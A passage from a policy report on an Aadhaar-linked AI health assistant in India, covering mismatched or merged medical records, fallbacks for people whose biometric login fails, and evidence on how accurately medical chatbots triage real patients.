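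To flag possible mismatches, the registration software scored how well each applicant's details matched the list of eligible people. Staff approved 53.6 million registrations with a score of zero or no score, 47% of all approvals. Of the 9.5 million applications they rejected, 41% had scores above 50. The authority said the score could mislead and that staff relied mainly on their own reading of the documents. Staff may often have been right, but their approach leaves no reliable way to identify doubtful registrations later.

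CAG analysed the data in 2021, so its counts are out of date, but they are still a useful guide to what an assistant's developers should test for.

### Living people marked as dead

CAG reported that PM-JAY's claims software allowed requests to treat patients it already listed as dead. The Wire's *Health Ministry Obfuscates CAG Findings on Ayushman Bharat* quotes the auditor's count of 88,760 patients who had died during treatment and 214,923 paid claims for new treatment of the same patients. The health ministry said hospitals had made the requests during ongoing treatment. The Wire objected that CAG was describing people who, according to the system, had died during an earlier treatment. Some hospitals may have billed for dead patients, and some clerks may have marked living patients as dead, but the total doesn't separate these cases.

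*Integrity of Medicare Customer Data*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office, found 835 records in Medicare, the country's public health insurance, with claims 100 days or more after the patient's recorded date of death. Officials checked the five longest gaps, one of them 102.5 years, and found that the dates of death had been entered wrongly.

India's government has deactivated more than 25 million Aadhaar numbers because the holders had died, according to Oneindia's *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers Deactivated After Deaths To Prevent Identity Fraud*. If one in a thousand of these deactivations was a mistake, 25,000 living people lost their number and couldn't log in with Aadhaar, like the old woman in Rajasthan whose pension stopped.

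Someone who logs in with a PIN might reach a record that gives a date of death. The date may come from another person whose record has merged with the user's, or the user may be a widower on his late wife's phone. In either case the medical history could be wrong for the user, so the assistant should stop relying on it and check with the user.

### Two Australians on one record

Australian officials call a record that two people share "intertwined". This usually happens when a clerk enrolling someone new selects an existing customer from the search results by mistake and types the new person's details over the old ones. Both people then have the same national health number, and the system stores their medical data together.

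The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2014 that the department running Medicare had recorded 34 intertwined records since 2011-12, in a database of 29.3 million. Every case was found through a customer's query, so the count excludes any that nobody noticed. In one case, a parent received an immunisation certificate for somebody else's child. The department had no procedure for separating the records safely.

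The department later began to search for intertwined Medicare records. That search found 17 data breaches in the national electronic health record in 2017-18, according to iTnews' *Data breaches rise in My Health Record system*, and 27 in another year, according to iTnews' *My Health Record data breaches fall*. These counts cover only breaches that reached the electronic health record, so they can't be compared with the earlier 34, but they show that a search can find cases without waiting for complaints. The privacy regulator said most of the breach notices it received concerned intertwined records. Even when the harm was not serious, the notices revealed faults that needed fixing (iTnews' *ADHA sees 'inconsequential' My Health Record data breach notices eroding trust*).

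The harm can be serious. One man had the same name and birth date as another Medicare customer. The other man's claims appeared on his record, and the system assigned his covid and flu vaccination certificates to someone else, according to Information Age's *Man compensated $10,000 over digital doppelganger*. In 2021 he was fully vaccinated but could not produce the digital certificate his employer required. He had to appeal to the chief executive to keep his job. In *Beware the digital doppelganger*, the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, found that the agency had failed to take reasonable steps from 2015 to 2021. She awarded him 10,000 Australian dollars and acknowledged that some of the agency's fixes now made it harder for him to use government services.

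A 2011 government estimate put the number of such pairs in Australia at only a few hundred. India must have far more. Suppose 100,000 women are called Sunita Devi and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. Five or six of them would share each birth date, so a name and a birth date would not be enough to tell them apart. If their documents gave only a year of birth, as many older people's do, about 2,000 of them would share each year.

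Merging apparent duplicate accounts can make matters worse. Some of Australia's intertwined records arose because staff wrongly treated two people as one. Duplicates are hard to identify. ANAO found 8.5 million records that matched another on full name, but only 76,020 when it added date of birth and 10,350 when it added address. When it loosened the test by using initials in place of first and middle names, it found up to 43,600, some of them probably twins. An assistant can partly make up for a history split over two accounts by asking the patient questions, but it is much harder to work out which parts of a merged history belong to her. The operator should therefore keep apparent duplicates separate until the patient confirms that both are hers.

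### What the assistant does with the wrong history

| What went wrong | What the assistant reads | What it may advise |
|---|---|---|
| Two people share a record | Another woman's penicillin allergy | Avoiding an antibiotic that she needs |
| One person has two accounts | The account without her allergy | The antibiotic that she is allergic to |
| A relative's profile is open | A grandson's age and weight | A child's dose for an adult |
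| Nobody linked her records | An empty list of illnesses | Treatment that suits a healthy person |
| The birth date is wrong | An age of 16, when she is 61 | Rest, for what may be a heart attack |
| The software misread a report | Haemoglobin of 11.1, when it was 7.1 | No treatment for severe anaemia |

A more capable model would not necessarily do better on these cases, because it could reason correctly from wrong facts. It could sometimes notice a contradiction in the record. A person's blood group normally stays the same for life, so two blood groups on one account suggest two people or a laboratory error. Visits to hospitals far apart on the same morning also suggest two people. But the model needs a fairly full record to find these clues, and few patients have one.

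Empty records will be the most common problem. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users have diabetes, and hospitals have linked the diagnosis for only 20% of them. Of every 1,000 users, 20 have diabetes on their record, 80 have it with nothing on their record, and 900 don't have it. If a user's record doesn't mention diabetes, the chance that they have it is 80 in 980, or 8.2%, only slightly below the 10% for all users. If hospitals linked 95% of diagnoses, that chance would fall to about half a percent, and the assistant could reasonably rely on the missing diagnosis. At present it should treat a missing diagnosis as unknown.

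If a record lists no allergies, the assistant should say, "I can't see any allergies on your record, but most records are incomplete. Has a medicine ever given you a rash or made it hard to breathe?" This is accurate and asks the patient for information the record may lack. "You have no allergies" is a claim about the patient that the record alone can't support.

### Misread reports

A patient who uploads her laboratory report avoids the linking problem, but software then has to read the report. Indian Pharma Post's *NHA integrates Google's Gemma 4 AI into Aarogya Setu 2.0* (2026) gives no error rate for the Google model and toolkit that do this in the government's app. Google initially optimised the toolkit for laboratory reports and clinical observations, so an operator shouldn't assume it reads handwritten prescriptions or discharge summaries as well.

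Small error rates add up because a report contains many numbers. Suppose the software reads 99.5% of values correctly and its errors are independent. A report with 20 values then has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one error. After six such reports, the patient's record has a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

Simple rules can catch some of these errors. Haemoglobin of 111 grams per decilitre is impossible, so the software can reject it and ask for a better photograph. It can't catch 11.1 in place of 7.1 this way, because both are plausible results. Misreading the units is also dangerous, since a blood sugar of 7 is slightly high in millimoles per litre but life-threateningly low in milligrams per decilitre. The software may also copy the printed normal range instead of the result, or read 5 June as 6 May and put results in the wrong order. Even a report it reads correctly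 may belong to the patient's husband, so it should compare the name on the page with the profile before saving anything.

An operator can measure the error rate with a few hundred real reports, used with the patients' permission. Two people separately type in each value, settle any differences, and compare the result with the software's output. The sample should include photographs of creased paper and photographs taken in bad light, because patients will send both. If the software gets all of 300 values right, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, so a small test can't show that it is safe. The operator should count misspelt test names separately from errors that would change the advice.

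### Checks before the assistant gives advice

Before it answers, the assistant should confirm the facts that matter to the question by asking, for example, "Which medicines do you take?" and comparing the answer with the record. A patient who doesn't know the names can photograph the packets. This question reveals nothing from the record, whereas "You take HIV medicine, is that right?" would disclose the diagnosis if a relative were holding the phone.

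The assistant should ask only questions that could change its answer. If 2% of users give up at each question, nearly 10% will have given up after five. It needs to ask Meena right away whether she is pregnant, and a man asking about an antibiotic whether he has any allergies.

What a patient says will sometimes conflict with the record. A cautious rule is to treat an allergy as real if the patient reports it or the record lists it, until a doctor or pharmacist settles the matter. Some people will get a second-choice drug because of a stranger's allergy in their record, but that is usually less dangerous than giving someone a drug they are allergic to. The rule doesn't suit every kind of fact. A pregnancy recorded 14 months ago is over, so the assistant needs to check the date of each fact, and it should believe a woman who says she is pregnant now, whatever her record shows.

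The assistant should show the source of any fact it uses from a record. With a line such as "Haemoglobin 11.1, City Laboratory, 3 March, read by software from your photo", the patient can open the photo and see that the printed value is 7.1. The assistant should also show whether the laboratory sent a value directly, software read it, or the patient typed it. If the patient can't read the report, the assistant can read the line aloud and a health worker can compare it with the paper.

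Patients also need a button marked "This isn't mine" that immediately stops the assistant from using a record, in this conversation and later ones. Correcting the hospital's copy will still take a complaint. Some patients will press the button by mistake, or to keep the assistant from considering an old diagnosis, so they need a way to undo it, and the assistant should still ask its safety questions. The operator should count these rejections, because Australia found its first 34 cases through customers' queries. If someone rejects records from two different hospitals, the account may contain two people's records, and the operator should stop using its history until a person has checked it.

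Household members need separate profiles, each with its own PIN, and the assistant should never use the phone number to choose whose history to open. It can begin by naming the person whose profile is open. If someone asks about morning sickness on a 61-year-old's profile, the assistant should ask who the question is for. A mother should be able to ask about her daughter without opening anyone's file, and the assistant should not save that conversation to the mother's history.

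Family members' records are easy to mix up even where ID numbering is good. The only duplicate card number that the Australian National Audit Office found in the Medicare database belonged to two members of one family, and Australia's electronic health record system had a breach because somebody registered the wrong parent for a child. Newborns' records are the most likely to be mixed up, because hospitals often file a baby's first tests under the mother's name. When Meena gives birth, her child should have its own profile from the first day, or the assistant may later mistake the baby's jaundice for hers.

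## Keeping a way in for people whose login fails

Some patients will fail even a well-chosen identity check. Whether they lose the service depends on the fallback, another way to be served when authentication fails. Researchers ran randomised experiments in two Indian states that added biometric checks to welfare programmes, one with a generous fallback and one with almost none.

### Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without a card

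In 2006, before Aadhaar existed, the southern state of Andhra Pradesh launched biometric smartcards for people on state pensions and workers in the rural jobs scheme, which guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. A cardholder pressed a finger to a payment agent's reader in her village, and the agent gave her the cash. Until then, workers had often handed their papers to a local official, who fetched the money from a post office and sometimes kept part of it.

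*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reports a test of the cards in eight districts with about 20 million rural people. A lottery chose 112 sub-districts to get the cards first and 45 others to get them two years later. The researchers compared nearly 16,000 household interviews with the government's payment records. Workers' weekly earnings from the jobs scheme rose by 24% although the government spent no more, because the share of the money that went missing fell from 30.8% to 18.1%.

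J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports in its summary *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India* that the poorest households did not lose out. Workers got their money six to ten days sooner, and 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system.

Two years after the launch, only half of all payments were made with the cards, largely because people had missed the enrolment drives. People paid without the cards still got their money in the village, where the agent checked their papers the old way and took a receipt. Officials could also override the fingerprint check for a cardholder whose scan failed.

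Theft did not fall for people without cards. If the entire reduction came from the half of payments made by card, theft on those payments must have dropped by about 25 percentage points, and most of the remaining theft was on payments made without a card. The state could afford that loss because the reduction in theft in the jobs scheme was worth nine times the cost of the system.

The trial compared the whole package with no package, so it can't show how much of the result came from the fallback. J-PAL reports only that the researchers believe the optional card was part of the reason nobody was harmed. The high approval may also have had little to do with fingerprints, since faster payment came from having an agent in the village, and people without cards benefited too.

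### What else differed in Jharkhand

In Jharkhand, where the fingerprint check cut some families off from their rations, only 53% of people at the online shops preferred the new system. The 2017 survey by Drèze and colleagues, which covered mostly small, remote villages, found more opposition. Among households that used the shops, 64% in villages with online machines and 70% in villages with offline machines wanted the machines removed.

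The two states differed in much more than their fallbacks. Andhra Pradesh paid cash, used cards that worked offline, and ranked third of 19 states on a governance index. Jharkhand distributed grain and ranked 17th. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that technology or competence explains the results, because they found no significant difference between Jharkhand's online and offline shops, and the state got machines running in over 90% of shops within six months.

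The researchers think the two states' results differed mainly because their governments had different goals. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, so it let workers and pensioners keep the money that officials had been stealing. It piloted its cards in other districts for four years, then rolled them out over three to five years without requiring them. Jharkhand, following central policy, wanted to save money. It made fingerprint checks compulsory while many ration cards still had no linked Aadhaar number, and it provided almost no backup for people whose checks failed.

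Two states are too few to separate these causes. But the operator of a health assistant can choose its fallback for failed logins and the pace of its rollout, though not how well its state is governed.

A later study from Andhra Pradesh by the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, gives some idea of how well an override can work once a state has moved to Aadhaar. In Krishna district in 2018–19, 2% of beneficiaries said they had missed rations because of a technical failure, and officials had usually resolved the problem quickly. If the machine failed, a village revenue officer could vouch for the person. The changeover had also temporarily interrupted 5% of pensions. Krishna is the richest district in the state, so poorer places would probably do worse.

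### The exceptions that exist on paper

India has had written rules on exceptions to its Aadhaar requirements since 2017. That autumn an 11-year-old girl died in Jharkhand, allegedly after her family lost its rations because it had no linked Aadhaar number. UIDAI then asked state governments not to deny benefits to people without Aadhaar, according to Factly's *While UIDAI requests States not to deny benefits to those without Aadhaar*. In December the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the central ministries, issued its own memorandum on exceptions. UIDAI's request and the memorandum are both annexes to its *Guidelines on use of Aadhaar* (2019), which UIDAI sent to officials again with its *Circular No 13 of 2025*.

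UIDAI has also stated that nobody may deny a patient medical care for lack of Aadhaar. Critics in The Quint's *UIDAI’s ‘Don’t Deny Services Over Aadhaar’ Order Dubbed Eyewash* replied that such an order had to come from the government. They had a point, because UIDAI doesn't run hospitals or ration shops.

Programmes have several kinds of fallback, and most need someone's approval. GConnect's *Exception Handling Measures for Aadhar Card* reproduces one of the most developed, from the health scheme for former soldiers. The times in the table are estimates based on how each procedure works.

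| Fallback | Who lets the person through | How long it takes | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message (Jharkhand rations) | Nobody, if the code arrives | Minutes with the registered phone; impossible without it | An ordinary transaction |
| Exception register (welfare generally) | The dealer or official | Minutes, if he is willing | An entry in the register |
| Another identity document (public nutrition centres) | The centre's worker | Minutes, but only until an Aadhaar number comes through | The document number, if she writes it down |
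| Health card issued on other documents (former soldiers) | The scheme's office | As long as an application takes | A separate electronic register, which officials review periodically |
| A local official vouches (Andhra Pradesh) | The village revenue officer | As long as it takes to find him | His approval in place of her fingerprint |
| A nominee collects (rations in some states) | The food department, in advance | Days or weeks to arrange, then no delay | The nominee's identity |
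| Offline matching (some ration shops) | The machine | Minutes, without a signal | Records that the dealer uploads later |
| Enrolment without fingerprints or irises (Aadhaar itself) | UIDAI staff | As long as a home visit takes to arrange | An Aadhaar number with no fingerprints behind it |

Some of these fallbacks require something the person lacks. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a poor widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and couldn't recover the number because most of the procedures required a registered phone or email address. The former soldiers' scheme asks a man whose fingerprints won't register to upload a screenshot of the software rejecting him.

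Some fallbacks work only when someone important takes an interest. In Kerala, Josymol P Jose could not give fingerprints and had no Aadhaar number, though the rules already allowed her to enrol without fingerprints. A UIDAI team went to her home after a central government minister stepped in, according to Biometric Update's *UIDAI urges use of biometrics exception to enroll disabled people in Aadhaar*.

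A health assistant therefore needs fallbacks that a patient can use alone, at night, without anyone's permission. The designs below are inferences from ration shops and clinics, because the evidence on fallbacks comes from welfare programs rather than AI assistants.

### Emergency advice before any login

Meena should be able to type "headache and blurred vision" on the first screen and read that she needs to go to a hospital today. The app can keep a short list of danger signs on the phone, so this works even when UIDAI or the operator's server is down. It should show 112, the national emergency number, because booking an ambulance through the government's health network may require the ABHA check again.

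People often mention the worst symptom late. A man may ask about antacids, start logging in to see his prescriptions, and only then remember that the pain has spread to his arm. The assistant should look for danger signs in every message, and every login screen needs an urgent-help button that keeps what the user has already typed.

This step can raise too many false alarms. If one conversation in 200 is a real emergency and the assistant sends one in five to hospital, 40 families get the warning for every real emergency. A family that has paid for a long trip over an ordinary headache may ignore the next warning.

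### Guest mode

In guest mode, a patient can ask a question without an account, and the assistant opens no records. This is often enough because, as Muralidharan and colleagues explain, using an identity check to link one visit to the next is useless when a person needs something only once. Their example is a hospital that admits anyone who tests positive for covid. A single question about a rash is similar.

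Guest mode should be on the first screen, beside the login. If it appears only after a failed login, a man who won't log in to ask about HIV will never find it.

The main weakness of guest access is that the assistant can't link returning guests to their earlier conversations. They have to explain everything again, and the operator can't warn them if it finds that the assistant's advice was wrong. The operator can reduce both problems by giving each guest a code that reopens the conversation and shows any correction. The code must be long enough that strangers can't easily guess it. With 10,000 conversations open, a random guess at a six-digit code would have a one in a hundred chance of opening someone's conversation, while ten digits would reduce that to one in a million. Guests who want to be warned directly could also leave a phone number.

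On a shared phone, the conversation should disappear when the guest closes it, and the code should not stay on the screen or arrive by text. A woman asking about an abortion might rather lose her history than leave it where her husband can read it.

An operator can also close guest mode gradually, without deciding to. A product team that wants more registered users may limit guests to three questions a day, then move the guest button into a menu. The operator should set the guest allowance in writing and report it each year. The quality of advice given without the user's records needs a separate test.

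### A phone line

A phone line serves people who have only a basic phone and people who can't read. The call should be free, and the service should call back anyone who leaves a missed call. But someone else may answer, so the service should start by asking who is speaking, without mentioning the health problem.

The phone line must not treat the calling number as proof of identity, since many people share a number. It should treat callers as guests unless they pass another check.

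Staffing a phone line with people is expensive. If 100,000 people a day try the assistant, 10% of them call instead, and each call lasts ten minutes, the line needs about 280 people, each talking for six hours a day. An AI voice removes most of this cost, but it can fail to follow an accent or mishear "fifteen" as "fifty" on a bad connection. It should repeat ages and doses back to the caller and offer a person after two misunderstandings. In a one-room house everyone can hear the caller, so the line should also accept answers by keypad.

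### A health worker who asks for the patient

India has about a million ASHAs, women whom the health system pays to link their villages to clinics. An ASHA with a smartphone can ask the assistant on behalf of a patient who has no phone or can't use one. She can also see what a language model can't, such as swollen legs or a child too weak to drink.

If a health worker uses her own account to help patients who can't log in, their ages, symptoms and conditions get mixed into her history. The assistant may then warn her off a medicine she needs, or give one patient advice based on another's history. The operator can prevent this with a separate worker mode. The worker logs in once, and each patient gets a new record that doesn't draw on any other. The patient's name should be optional. If the patient later opens an account, she can choose to move the record into it.

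The phone number must also be optional. Otherwise, an ASHA (community health worker) in a hurry may enter her own number for forty patients, much as insurance staff entered made-up ones.

Some patients won't want the worker's help. She is usually a neighbour, and a woman may not want to tell her about a violent husband or a sexually transmitted infection. Other patients may be on bad terms with her, and some workers may ask for a small payment. Guest mode and the phone line therefore have to remain available alongside this fallback.

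The work also takes time, and the worker should be paid a fixed monthly amount for it. If she were paid per question, she would have a reason to invent patients, and the operator could end up with records of people who don't exist. Muralidharan and colleagues warn of a similar problem in classes where the instructor is paid by headcount and may register passers-by as students.

### Limiting abuse without closing the fallback

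The amount of proof required should depend on what the fallback gives access to. Guest mode, the phone line and the worker's blank page give general advice, which is cheap to provide. At the earlier estimate of 6 rupees a conversation, if one guest conversation in five were abuse, it would add 1.50 rupees to the cost of each legitimate one. If the operator limits questions per device, emergencies shouldn't count towards the limit, and phones in worker mode need a much higher limit.

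Medical records need stronger protection, because a jealous husband can pretend that his wife's login has failed. A patient who can't pass the Aadhaar check could use a PIN she set earlier, or show another document to a clinic worker who records his own name as vouching for her. Access might then last a day, and the patient should get a notice with a button to cancel the access. Her husband may read the notice, so she should be able to have it sent to the clinic instead.

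The operator should check these approvals afterwards, so that patients don't have to wait for a second signature. It can compare each worker's number of approvals with those of others who serve similar villages, and visit the workers who stand out. A high number doesn't prove cheating, since a village of old farmers will have many people with worn fingerprints.

Capping exceptions would do more harm than the abuse of them. If officials allowed exceptions for at most 5% of patients, a health worker in a village where 15% fail the check would have to turn away two-thirds of those patients. She would choose which ones, and she might start with the people least able to complain.

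The bank agents faked failures because they wanted the manual payment. In a health assistant, the risk of people faking failures for money is mainly in the insurance and prescription functions, so the operator can keep its closest checks for those.

### What deadlines do

A fallback can also end when a deadline passes. Since 2024 India's central government has pressed everybody named on a ration card to complete e-KYC with a biometric check. Onmanorama's *90% of yellow, pink ration card holders in Kerala missed mustering* (2024) reported that fewer than 10% of Kerala's 15.4 million priority cardholders had done so by the first deadline. The machines had broken down on the day the state tried to begin. Kerala kept giving out rations. If it had enforced the deadline, nearly 14 million people would have lost their rations.

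By late October 2024, 12.6 million people in Kerala had finished ration card mustering, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala extends deadline for ration card mustering to Nov 5* (2024). Staff were visiting bedridden people at home, and the state had asked for an online method for residents studying or working elsewhere.

Other states have also extended their ration card e-KYC deadlines. Odisha had completed 96% of its e-KYC when it added two months, to the end of February 2026, and promised not to cancel any cards (Mishra, *Odisha govt extends ration card e-KYC deadline*). Telangana added a month, to the end of August (Deccan Chronicle, *Telangana Extends Ration e-KYC Deadline to August 31*, 2026).

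Karnataka postponed its deadline from 30 September to 20 October because of crowds at the shops and server failures, Hruthin (2026) reported in the newspaper *Kannada Prabha*. Hruthin also reported that the state refused to accept checks people had done at home with the central government's own app. This left people no way to avoid the queue. The state later set a final date of 10 November and warned that people who missed it could lose their cash benefits.

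The deadline causes part of the queue. If a district has a million people to check and its shops can check 10,000 a day, the work takes 100 days. If half of those people wait until the last ten days, 50,000 arrive each day, and four out of five go home without being checked.

The consequences became more serious in autumn 2026. The food ministry told states to freeze the ration cards of people who had not bought grain for six months in a row, starting on 1 October, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that the order covers 15.8 million cards, whose holders have three months to reactivate them by e-KYC. In Jharkhand, officials had already begun removing some of the names flagged for not collecting grain, Punjabi Jagran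 reported in August.

On 23 October Kerala asked the central government for more time (Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026)). The order would first affect 44,279 of the state's priority cards, according to Mohanan in the newspaper *Metro Vaartha*. The three months end around the new year, so it is too early to say how many people will get their cards back.

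The ministry reasonably wants to find people who hold a ration card only to qualify for schemes such as Ayushman Bharat. But a widow whose fingerprint never scans may also stop going to the ration shop, and after six months her card looks just as inactive. To reactivate it, she has to pass the kind of check that drove her away. Muralidharan and colleagues had recommended deleting a card only after at least 12 months of continuous non-use and a visit to the household.

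Most people in Kerala who missed the first e-KYC date in 2024 passed within seven months. The government told the Parliament of India that e-KYC "does not lead to any marginalization" because it removes only ineligible people, but this wrongly assumes that everyone who fails to complete it is ineligible.

In 2013, the government tried to tie the cooking gas subsidy to Aadhaar, but too few people had linked their numbers. It suspended the scheme and relaunched it the next year with a second way to receive the money. That is a precedent for changing course on its later rule, which made authentication compulsory for subsidised gas from October 2026.

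An operator adding an Aadhaar login to an existing health assistant should follow Andhra Pradesh and set no date for closing the old way in. It can encourage people to switch, for example by showing test results to those who use the new login, and check after a year who still hasn't. If it must close dormant accounts, it should let people reopen them with a PIN or a clinic's help, because a patient may have stopped using the assistant after the Aadhaar login failed.

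## Testing the advice for people with and without a login

A patient who uses guest mode or a phone line because her login failed may get worse advice than one who logged in. The assistant knows less about her, and she may find it harder to explain what is wrong. An operator has to test for this directly, because most published tests used written cases or people who were already comfortable online.

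### Good models, poor results with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the strongest experiment so far on ordinary people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two scenarios each. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

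When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

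The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often failed to pick it out from among the wrong suggestions. The advice also depended on wording. One participant wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model sent them to the emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase and was advised to take aspirin and stay home, according to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

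These models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable, so the gap is probably smaller now. Participants were also acting out an illness and could forget a symptom that a real patient would feel. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. A registered trial described on Syfrah would come close, since it compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers a trial on the Google Health App, offered to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated conversations with Google's new agents as more comprehensive than those with a plain chatbot, and about equally safe. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether any of the chatbots beat a web search.

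Exam scores are a poor substitute for such trials. In some scenarios, people scored below 20% when consulting models that got over 80% of the related medical exam questions right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a second model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict which conditions real people would miss.

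Developers now widely use simulated patients to test health chatbots. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes such tests in three countries, including one of a respiratory screening service in India, with 43 expert-labelled scenarios. These tests are cheap enough to repeat after every software change and can catch gross errors, but an operator can't learn from them how Meena would describe her headache.

### How often chatbots underrate an emergency

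In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, soon tested it with 60 scenarios, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance. The chatbot usually recognised a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but it rated more than half of the emergencies too low, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In one asthma case it listed early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. *CARE-Bench* (2026) puts the share of underrated emergencies at 51.6% and reports that the chatbot also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care.

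The advice also changed when a scenario included a relative or friend who played down the symptoms. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), this made the odds of a different recommendation 11.7 times higher in borderline cases, and the new recommendation was mostly less urgent. This is a serious problem for a woman whose mother-in-law is beside her and dismisses her symptoms as tiredness.

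OpenAI told Riddle that the Mount Sinai study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, and that it had since fixed some of the problems in the older model that the British experiment tested. It has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer doesn't help much, because a frightened patient will still ask whether to go to hospital.

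The point about realism is partly right. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the 51.6% came from 33 of 64 answers about four scenarios, and that 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. They then ran the original scenarios on six 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, as in the Mount Sinai test, they underrated 17% of the emergencies. When they got the same facts in a patient's words and answered in prose, they underrated 50%. But all of those underrating answers told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours".

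So nobody should quote 52% as the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. The prose answers raise another problem for India, because three in five made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. Meena has no blood pressure cuff, so "Go to hospital if your reading is high" helps her only if the assistant also tells her what to do when she can't take a reading. In a diabetic emergency, the models did tell patients who couldn't test their blood to go to hospital. An operator should check that every conditional answer also tells patients what to do if they can't check the condition.

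### When a health worker uses the tool

A trained worker can ask about what a patient leaves out, so results should be better. The best-known study, reported in 2025, covered 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. Penda worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though the study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards. Penda's clinicians examine the patient and make the decision themselves. An ASHA has far less training and may be less able to notice when the assistant is wrong.

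A Google chatbot has taken medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation under safety criteria set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The study also had no comparison group.

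An AI system for tracking fevers agreed closely with village health workers in four districts of Uganda, according to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026). That is useful to know, but the system and the workers could be making the same mistakes.

The evidence from India is mostly about how AI tools are used. Rural health workers have tools to screen for tuberculosis and monitor newborns, and these have to fit into the routines of already stretched staff, according to CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026). Around 100 ASHAs in Assam helped design a multilingual voice chatbot for cervical cancer screening, according to webindia123's *Assam ASHAs help co-design AI platform for cervical cancer screening* (2026), but the project is still at the design stage. The consultation count for eSanjeevani's AI tool measures its reach, not its accuracy.

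### Indian languages and speech

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin et al., 2024) compared models' answers to health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi and found that they were worse outside English. Those models are now very old, but *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) found that the language of the question still affects how accurately models diagnose.

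Other countries have done more than India to test AI advice on emergencies in their own languages. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave a commercial model symptom descriptions in Japanese and scored its recommended action on a ten-step scale from waiting to calling an ambulance. The model kept underrating dangerous symptoms, even with settings that made its answers more repeatable. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six models in Chinese, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 cases, some with deliberately misleading details. An Indian operator could do the same in Hindi, Bhojpuri or Santali for the cost of hiring some doctors and translators.

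Translating an English test isn't enough, because patients describe their symptoms in everyday language. A Hindi speaker may call heart trouble *ghabrahat*, a word for unease that can also mean anxiety. If the software interprets it as "anxiety", the model may miss the possibility of a heart attack. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even within a single language, strong models change their recommendations in response to medically irrelevant differences in wording.

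Speech recognition adds another step that can fail. Suppose the software recognizes each important word correctly 95% of the time, and a conversation contains four of them, such as the symptom, its duration, the medicine and the dose. If the errors are independent, nearly one conversation in five will contain at least one mistake. These figures are invented, and the operator should measure the real ones with recordings of old people, women and speakers of local dialects, made on cheap phones in noisy rooms.

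### How a login biases the evidence

Suppose 90% of an assistant's users log in, and 4% of the advice they get is harmful. The other 10% use guest mode, where 12% of the advice is harmful. Of every 1,000 conversations, 36 logged-in ones and 12 guest ones will contain harmful advice, so the true rate is 4.8%, and guests receive a quarter of the harmful advice. An operator that tests only logged-in users will report 4%. These numbers are illustrative, but testing only logged-in users will understate the harm whenever guests get worse advice.

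A stricter login can make the service look safer. Suppose the operator tightens the check, and 100 of the 900 logged-in users no longer get in. They were older and sicker than the rest, and 10% of their conversations included harmful advice. The remaining 800 users have 26 harmful conversations, so the reported rate falls from 4% to 3.25%. Nobody is getting better advice, and the 100 people now have to manage without their records.

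Guests may get worse advice because they are harder to help, for instance if they are older or describe their symptoms in a language the model handles badly. The assistant also has less information about them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues provide the nearest estimate of the effect of missing information. Half of their scenarios included measurements such as blood tests, and half did not. The six models' prose answers were right 84.7% of the time with measurements and 72.6% without, and were about three times as likely to be too relaxed without them. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the benchmark kept the same correct answer after removing the evidence for it.

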